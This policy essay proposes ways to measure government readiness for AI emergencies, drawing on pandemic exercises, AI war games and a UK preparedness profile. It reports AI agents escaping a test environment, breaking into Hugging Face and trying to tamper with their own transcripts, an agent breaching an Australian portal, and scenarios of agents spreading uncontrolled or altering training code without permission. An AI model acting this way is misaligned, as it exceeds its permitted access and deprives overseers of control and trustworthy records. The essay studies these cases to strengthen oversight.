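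HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that government policy put HHS in charge of the response without giving it the means to lead. HHS could not assign tasks to other departments and lacked the money to pay them for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other medical supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and foreign factories could not have made up the shortage. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also sent separate briefings to the White House, so participants did not know which was official.

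These problems mattered within months. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, records that HHS and FEMA said they had not been able to fix them before the pandemic. In March 2020, FEMA took over leadership of the COVID-19 response from HHS, although the exercise had assumed that FEMA would not lead. The agencies had a better excuse than their British counterparts, because they had only about five months between the exercise and the first American cases, while Britain had more than three years after Cygnus.

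But many of the problems were much older. GAO counted 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which several federal departments rehearsed for biological emergencies. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 problems that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information sharing. After an anthrax exercise in 2010, for example, a federal report found that states needed a clearer understanding of what information each agency required. In 2019 the states still weren't sure which channels to use. Agencies did not routinely compare results to find out why the same problems kept recurring.

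GAO also examined 28 exercises whose reports listed the capacities being tested, and none included supply chain security. Shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies then became one of the main problems in the early response to COVID-19.

### Do exercises help only if someone acts on the findings?

Both exercises identified weaknesses, but the weaknesses remained and later caused trouble in the pandemic. This may be another reason the Global Health Security Index's item on exercises barely predicted COVID-19 deaths.

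Exercises can also help before they produce any findings. Local forums revised their plans to prepare for Cygnus, and HHS and FEMA staff learned during Crimson Contagion how each other's agencies worked. But these benefits disappear as people change jobs.

Acting on the findings may not be enough either. American officials used lessons from earlier outbreaks and exercises to rewrite their main plan for biological emergencies in 2017, but nobody had shown that the improved plan would work. Crimson Contagion then revealed that it did not explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in charge. Even if Britain had acted on all 22 lessons from Cygnus, it would probably still have lacked mass testing, because the exercise had not covered it.

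Two exercises also cannot prove how much difference repairs would have made. South Korea's record suggests that repairs matter a great deal, but South Korea had lived through a deadly outbreak, which gives politicians a much stronger reason to spend money than an exercise does. A cautious conclusion is that an exercise measures preparedness on the day it takes place, and that preparedness makes lasting gains when somebody fixes a fault and a later test confirms the repair.

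### War games about AI

Chan and colleagues recommend that countries run war games to simulate an intelligence explosion. Several AI war games already exist, and all are discussion exercises.

RAND designed its Infinite Potential series for busy officials, so each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Typically, 10 to 16 people play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend one to the President. Each scenario combines an immediate crisis with a sign that AI is about to transform the world (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

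*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that began with a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker. About a week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players' preferred responses differed widely, and were often incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. They wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, backup systems for essential services, and a plan, which they thought the United States lacked, for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

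RAND has since widened the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games, played by 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, that took the method to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Such officials might have to advise real ministers in a crisis, so the practice could be useful even if the scenario never happens.

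The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, offers a tabletop exercise to outside groups, according to its *About Us*. Players represent the American and Chinese governments, AI companies, safety advocates and Europe. Another player represents the AI systems, whose goals may be friendly, hostile or mixed. In one game, a capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the human side won easily. In another, the capable and worried government was China's, and the AI systems won easily, partly because China had less influence over the other players.

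Intelligence Rising is more like a strategy game. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules the following year. Players run the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years found that races between players made the game's world less stable. They also found that companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

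The main weakness of all these games as evidence is that their designers decide how the world works. Players of RAND's cyberattack game thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, but the scenario specified how far the agents had spread. Running it another 40 times would show more about how officials think, but not whether agents could spread that far. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising have the same weakness, and their lessons also come from the people who ran them. RAND's Girven acknowledges that the policy field his games address is "still largely speculative".

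Games are better for finding out which assumptions matter. In the two AI Futures Project games, the result reversed when who led the pause changed, so planners know to study each country's influence more closely. But two games are far too few to tell whether that change, the players' skill or luck caused the reversal.

War games also can't measure response times, because a week of the scenario can pass between two turns. Their results can still suggest which tasks to time. Players in RAND's game wanted to know who was behind the attack, so an evaluator could give analysts realistic computer records and measure how long they take to identify the right source.

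### Three incidents in 2026

Three events in 2026 tested parts of the response to AI, although nobody had planned them as tests. The dates below are as exact as public accounts allow.

| | Medicare portal breach | Hugging Face break-in | Lattice cryptography results |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal | OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into another company | An Anthropic model found a new attack on a family of encryption methods |
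| Detection | Between June and September | By July | Before 30 November |
| Notification | Australian government told in September | Public told in July | Public told on 30 November |
| Action | Government still planning tougher rules in November | Independent investigation in August; American guidance for developers in October | Expert assessment published on 30 November; response from the US standards agency by 3 December |

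#### The Medicare portal

The Australian case mainly tested notification, and the result was poor. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the breach took place in June and the government did not hear of it until September. That is a delay of between 63 and 121 days, whereas the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks allows one day for notification after detection.

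Which function failed depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it knew in June, it was slow to tell the government. If it found out only in September, its monitoring failed, though it may have reported the breach promptly. Either way, the government apparently did not detect an intrusion into its own portal, and better reporting by OpenAI would not fix that weakness.

The Australian prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Like the swine flu pandemic, a breach with minor effects is weak evidence of how the country would cope with a severe breach.

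#### The Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders learned about this incident sooner. OpenAI disclosed it in July and worked with Hugging Face on the response. Chan and colleagues cite an independent investigation published in August by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They also cite Anthropic's July account of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and an August report by the AI Security Institute on unsanctioned agent behaviour in its cyber tests. When a test environment fails at one organisation, others should check their own, and these reports suggest that at least some did.

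Containment failed, and because the agents had tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, investigators needed records that the agents could not alter. How quickly OpenAI stopped the agents would have to be timed in minutes or hours from the logs, since July and August are only the dates of publication. Similarly, the three months between the disclosure and new federal guidance are not a measure of how long developers took to make repairs.

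#### The cryptography results

Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on it with results found by an internal model. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. On the same day, a panel of cryptographers published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026). The panel found that the attack did not break the main American standards, but expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. By 3 December, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, had assessed the results and announced that it remained confident in them (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

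Preparation probably explains much of the speed. The panel could hardly have assessed four technical papers on the day they appeared, so it must have seen the results earlier. Most of the verification was therefore complete before the results became public. The response time would be longer than three days if it were measured from when the model found the attack.

The evidence was also unusually easy to check. A computer had verified the proofs in Lean, a language for checking mathematics, so experts could focus on what the results meant for real systems. By contrast, people investigating a break-in by an agent have to reconstruct events from records that may be incomplete or false.

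Anthropic had a reason to publish because the results demonstrated what its model could do, whereas OpenAI had to disclose failures. It was also clear that NIST should respond, since it is responsible for the standards. NIST only had to decide that the standards could stay unchanged. If the attack had broken them, organisations around the world would have had to replace their encryption, which could take years.

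In a less open case the same week, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, which had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods. Outsiders can't measure how long that response took because they don't know when it began.

Governments could prepare in the same way by appointing a standing panel, bound by confidentiality, before an incident occurs. The panel could examine a developer's evidence within days and publish its view when the incident becomes public. It would take longer to assess a break-in than a proof, but it wouldn't have to spend the first weeks choosing experts and negotiating their access.

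### How to score an exercise

Before an exercise starts, the organisers should write down a deadline for each function and define what counts as completing it. For a decision, this could be a signed order. Otherwise they can describe almost any performance as a useful learning experience.

Suppose that an evaluator plants a harmless program that imitates an agent outside its developer's control. She times five functions, gives the organisations eight weeks to repair what went wrong, and then tests the failed functions again without warning:

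| Function | Deadline | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer notices | 1 hour | 40 minutes | Not needed |
| Developer tells the government | 4 hours | 3 hours | Not needed |
| Experts confirm the problem | 12 hours | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| Minister decides | 6 hours | 15 hours | 14 hours |
| Data centre stops the program | 2 hours | Never | 90 minutes |

The organisations met two of the five deadlines at first and four after the repairs. That is good progress, but the whole response would still take just over 30 hours, and the limit is 25. The minister's decision accounts for all of the excess, so further improvements to the data centre would be a poor use of money.

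The evaluator should not work for any of the organisations taking part. Public Health England delivered Cygnus, took part in it and wrote the report on it, and HHS did the same for Crimson Contagion. Both reports were frank, so organisations that evaluate their own exercises don't always hide their faults. But HHS's evaluation team mainly compared what players did with existing plans and policies, and under that method officials can get credit for following a bad plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the design of each exercise, so that somebody asks what would happen if the emergency took a different course.

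Independence matters even more after the exercise, when attention has moved elsewhere and officials have to admit what they haven't fixed. The simplest measure of this is:

repair rate = faults that pass a retest ÷ faults found

For Cygnus, at most 8 of 22 items (36%) had been completed and retested after 44 months. The true figure may be lower, because the official chart recorded only whether work was complete. Evaluators should list the most serious faults separately, since organisations tend to fix the easy ones first and a single fatal weakness can outweigh all the repairs.

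The inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, and to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. That schedule is much too slow for AI. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only research tasks that take people seconds, but can now complete ones that take hours or days. An exercise held in 2023 would have prepared officials for a very different danger. Short drills are cheap enough to repeat every few weeks, with a new scenario whenever developers begin using a much more capable model.

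Publishing the results could help an attacker if they list unrepaired weaknesses. HHS told readers of its report on Crimson Contagion to lock it away when unattended, and the public obtained it only through a freedom of information request in September 2020. The inquiry allows exceptions for national security. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the deadlines, the times and the number of faults that have passed a retest, but keep the technical details secret. The UK government already promises to track its commitments to the inquiry on a dashboard. A similar dashboard for AI exercises would be most useful if it counted a fault as repaired only after an outsider had tested the repair.

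## Building a measure of preparedness

Exercises and incidents show how well people performed particular tasks. A measure of preparedness has to use these results to estimate whether a whole response would work, including the parts nobody has tested.

### Response reliability

When Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck in 2005, the United States had spent three years and billions of dollars on emergency equipment, plans and exercises, but the response was still poor. Nobody had known beforehand how the system was likely to perform, which Brian Jackson identifies as a further failure in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, a 2008 paper for RAND. Officials had mostly counted what was easy to count. Jackson proposes that they instead estimate "response reliability", the likelihood that a response system will perform as intended, by examining how the system could break down.

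His example is a city that plans to evacuate people by bus. If the residents of a small block of flats depend on one bus with a 20% chance of breaking down, and there is no spare, the plan is at best 80% reliable. Someone counting assets would see that the bus has enough seats and conclude that the residents could get out.

Suppose the city buys a spare that is just as likely to break down, and has one driver with a 90% chance of turning up:

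chance that the evacuation works = (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 0.9 ≈ 86%

The city can now afford either a third bus or a second driver. An inventory would count either one as one more asset, but a third bus would raise the chance of success to 89%, while a second driver, as dependable as the first, would raise it to 95%. These figures assume that failures are independent. If all the buses are kept in a depot that floods, spare buses add little.

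Jackson also separates failures that stop the whole response from those that only slow it down. A city that loses one of its four buses can still evacuate everyone if the remaining buses can finish their trips before the hurricane arrives.

The best evidence against counting assets is a study he cites of 19 American health departments. All but one reported having a process for answering urgent calls about disease at any hour. When researchers tested them, only two consistently met the standard. The sample was small and not random, but an index based on whether departments reported having a process would have given 18 of the 19 full marks.

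Response reliability has its own weaknesses as a measure. Evaluators can include only the failures they think of, and for rare emergencies they often have to guess how likely each failure is. People also improvise when something breaks, so the calculation can underestimate reliability. Jackson accepts that evaluators may be able to give only broad ratings, such as "high" and "medium", rather than distinguish differences of a few percentage points.

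His paper proposed the method, and he wanted trials to find out whether it was useful. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, later analysed reports from real incidents and showed that such records can be used to estimate past performance. That analysis was exploratory, and whether the estimates would forecast the next response is a separate question.

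### A design in six steps

The same approach can be applied to automated AI research:

1. Choose the event and the pace of progress. Suppose that agents at a frontier developer begin to do most of the work on their successor, and that some of them alter its training code without permission. The pace is ten times today's.
2. List the functions needed. The government must at least see what is happening, decide what to do and pause the research. A full profile would also cover containing escaped systems and absorbing the harm.
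3. Fix a standard and a time limit for each function. The limits have to fit inside the response window. If the first sign comes a year of progress, at today's pace, before the point of no return, the window is about 36 days. Limits of 14 days for seeing, 5 for deciding and 1 for pausing add up to 20, which leaves 16 days to spare. Above about 18 times today's pace, the same limits would be too long.
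4. Find the ways each function could fail. For every step, evaluators ask what could go wrong, whether it would stop the response or only delay it, and whether there is a backup.
5. Collect evidence from drills, incidents and company logs. Where there is none, evaluators can use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own.
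6. Report a profile, with one row for each function and the weakest first. It has no overall score, because an average lets strong functions hide a fatal weakness.

### A scale of evidence

Evaluators also need a common way to record how good the evidence for each function is. Here is a five-level scale, with invented examples for deciding:

| Level | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing public | No public evidence reaches the next level | Ministers promise to take the danger seriously |
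| Written plan | A document names who acts, what they do and by when | A rule gives the technology secretary five days to decide |
| Funded and staffed | The people named have the money, authority and information they need | A minister, a lawyer and a technical adviser are on call every night |
| Exercised | They met the standard and the time limit in a drill they knew about | The minister signs a valid practice order on day four |
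| Performed under surprise | They met both in an unannounced test or a real incident | The minister signs a valid order in a real emergency |

The fourth level requires participants to pass a drill, not just take part in one. Evaluators should report a failed drill beside the level so that readers can tell a government that failed a drill from one that never held one.

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the capacity, so an excellent arrangement that is kept secret could be rated "Nothing public". The gaps between levels are not equal, so numbering the levels and adding them up would be a mistake. Each rating also needs a date, and should lapse when key staff leave or developers start using a much more capable model.

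### The United Kingdom in December 2026

This illustrative profile applies the design to the British government. It draws only on public documents, and a blank cell means the answer is unknown.

| Function | Standard and time limit | Highest level reached | Result under surprise | Time taken | Most serious known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The research stops and outsiders confirm it: 1 day | Nothing public | | | Ministers have no power designed for this, and the computers may be abroad |
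| Deciding | The minister with the legal power signs an order or records why not: 5 days | Nothing public | | | The new AI Cabinet Committee came with no published trigger or deadline |
| Seeing | The AI Security Institute tells ministers what the new systems can do: 14 days | Funded and staffed | Anthropic withheld a new model in September 2026 | | Access depends on the developers and on Washington |

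#### Pausing

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel said in a parliamentary debate that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangered the public (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026)). He slightly overstated the point, because ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act to order a shutdown. But the Act is a general emergency law and doesn't require data centres to be able to carry out such an order.

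Sobel wanted to add a last-resort power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces a clause that fits his description. The clause would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises.

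Even this clause might not have covered automated AI research. It applied to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it could have excluded a model that only its developer's researchers used. The minister also needed grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise a network, and rapid progress alone would not have met that test.

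In September the UK government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). That argument is good for a model running in California but poor for research running in a British data centre.

#### Deciding

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) publicised the measures the same day. The scale gives no credit for a promised team, but the rating should rise if the team is now on call.

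There is some evidence that warnings can reach the top of government quickly. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November and asked what they were seeing in their own research. The AI Security Institute's letter to him is dated the next day, and he announced the new committee on the Monday. But this was not a test of the function, because he was not deciding whether to halt anyone's research and faced no deadline.

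Another evaluator might reasonably rate deciding as "written plan", since the Civil Contingencies Act sets out how ministers make emergency regulations and the committee has a named chairman. The stricter rating seems better because neither fact establishes who must decide about a developer's research, or by when.

#### Seeing

The evidence is strongest for seeing. Narayan says the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Budget adds £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the Prime Minister's Office does not specify how much of either sum will go to testing.

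In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Hiring more specialists would not have helped, because the institute did not have access to the model.

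An analysis of possible failures could have caught this in advance. In the June debate on the cyber bill, the chair of the Commons science committee had already pointed to an American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. An analyst that month therefore had good reason to list a US government decision among the ways the institute could fail.

The institute kept some access, since by the end of November it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But testing a model doesn't show how much research a company's agents do. The figures on this that Faisal quotes from the institute's letter come from the companies. For example, OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This suggests the institute still relies partly on what developers choose to disclose.

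Parliament may change that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that Britain lacks a legal right to test models, controls on internal deployment, incident reporting and a power to stop. A government amendment to the cyber bill would let ministers inspect AI companies, make developers test their models and punish those that refuse, according to Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The amendment would reach foreign developers through the British energy companies and data centres that use their models, so it might not cover a model that a developer kept in-house. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same amendment, and reports that further regulations and a consultation would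 have to follow. The bill had not passed by the end of November, so it earns no credit yet.

The profile suggests different priorities from an inventory. Britain has spent more on seeing than on any other function, though its staff there are already strong and the bottleneck is access. Deciding would be much cheaper to improve. If ministers published a trigger that names the decision-maker and the deadline, then held a drill, that function could rise several levels within weeks.

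### Checking the measure without an intelligence explosion

Evaluators can find out whether their ratings mean anything by using them to make forecasts. Before each drill, they would write down the chance that each function will meet its standard and time limit, and keep the forecasts from the people being tested. Afterwards they would calculate:

forecast error = average of (forecast − result)²

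The error is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower error is better. Suppose the evaluators give five drills chances of success of 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 20%, and the first three succeed while the other two fail. Their error is 0.068, whereas someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

With only five drills, luck could easily make them look better than they are. Testing three functions at five organisations every quarter would produce 60 results a year, roughly the number needed to detect a moderate correlation. Somewhat more would actually be needed, because results from the same organisation tend to be alike.

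Smaller incidents can provide more results. For example, evaluators could forecast whether a developer will tell the government within a day the next time one of its agents breaks into an outside system. They would have to make the forecast before the incident, because afterwards it is easy to believe that the outcome was predictable.

Success on a small scale may not carry over to an extreme event. Jackson warns that a city able to evacuate 50 people in one bus may be unable to evacuate 50,000. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) proposes designing exercises around likely points of failure, so that the results also apply to incidents that differ from the scenario. Reaching the right minister at night matters in almost any AI emergency, so the results of drilling that step should apply more widely than those of rehearsing one detailed scenario.

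#### Two independent teams

Two teams should also rate the same functions without consulting each other. Suppose they give the same level in 42 of 60 cases, or 70%, and would have agreed in 30% by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 57%

That leaves plenty of room for improvement. The evaluators should review the 18 disagreements, which may come from vague definitions, as with the British rating for deciding.

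Another useful comparison would be between a team with only public documents and a team with full access. If the second team often found that functions the first had rated "nothing public" worked well, readers would know that public profiles were too harsh, and roughly by how much.

#### Dropping useless indicators

Evaluators should drop indicators that do not improve their forecasts. Among the 19 health departments, having a process for urgent calls was a nearly useless indicator, because 18 of them had one and at most two of those consistently met the standard.

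Dropping indicators too soon is also a mistake, because a useful one can look worthless in a handful of tests. Some capacities are necessary even though they don't help predict results. For example, if every government in a sample had the legal power to halt a training run, that power could not explain why some did better than others. Evaluators should keep such items on a separate checklist.

### Objections to measuring preparedness

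Publishing weaknesses could help adversaries, including an AI system trying to avoid detection. Some weaknesses are already public. Sobel told Parliament openly that Britain had no kill switch, and a Commons committee has since listed the missing power in a published report, so repeating this in a profile would add little risk. Publishing the hours when nobody is watching a developer's alarms would be riskier. A government could publish the level and date for each function but keep the failure analysis confidential, as Chan and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive metrics of automated research. However, outsiders cannot press for repairs to weaknesses they don't know about.

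The objection that assessors depend on those they assess is harder to answer. The AI Security Institute needs developers' permission to test their models, and it is part of the government, so it should not rate the government. Parliament could commission and pay the evaluators, but they would still need information from the developers, who could refuse to provide it.

If a developer withholds access, evaluators should record a failure under "seeing" rather than leave the cell blank, so that the refusal at least doesn't make the government look prepared. The profile is meant to show whether ministers would find out, not who is to blame, so the failure should be recorded even if that may seem unfair to a government that did everything it could.

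Legal powers would reduce the dependence, but they might also delay the release of models in Britain. Smith argues that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays them. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures do not show that inspections would make the delays worse, but ministers should expect some companies to threaten longer delays.

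Measuring also takes time away from preparing, and the specialists most needed for drills often have the most other work. The time required varies widely with the kind of test. A two-day drill for six specialists uses 12 working days, or 0.6% of the about 2,000 that an institute with 100 specialists has in a month. Exercise Cygnus involved more than 950 people over three days, so it took at least 2,850 working days, not counting the months of planning. Evaluators should therefore run small drills often and large exercises rarely. They should also not retest a failed function until someone has repaired it, since they would learn little from another failure.

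A stronger reason for the effort, according to Jackson, is that it can save money. If a city's buses are very likely to break down, the city wastes almost all the money it spends on training more drivers until someone notices that the buses are the problem.

People will try to game any published measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. Officials can publish a plan just to gain a level, but an unannounced test is harder to game because the easiest way to pass it is to be ready. A government could still cheat by choosing an easy event or a generous time limit, so outsiders should set both. It could also neglect every function that evaluators don't test, which is a reason to choose some at random each time.

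None of this would prevent gaming entirely, but evaluators could watch for it by comparing results on announced and unannounced drills. If a government's pass rate rises from 70% to 95% on announced drills from one year to the next but falls from 60% to 55% on unannounced ones, its officials have probably learned to pass the test without getting better at responding to an emergency.
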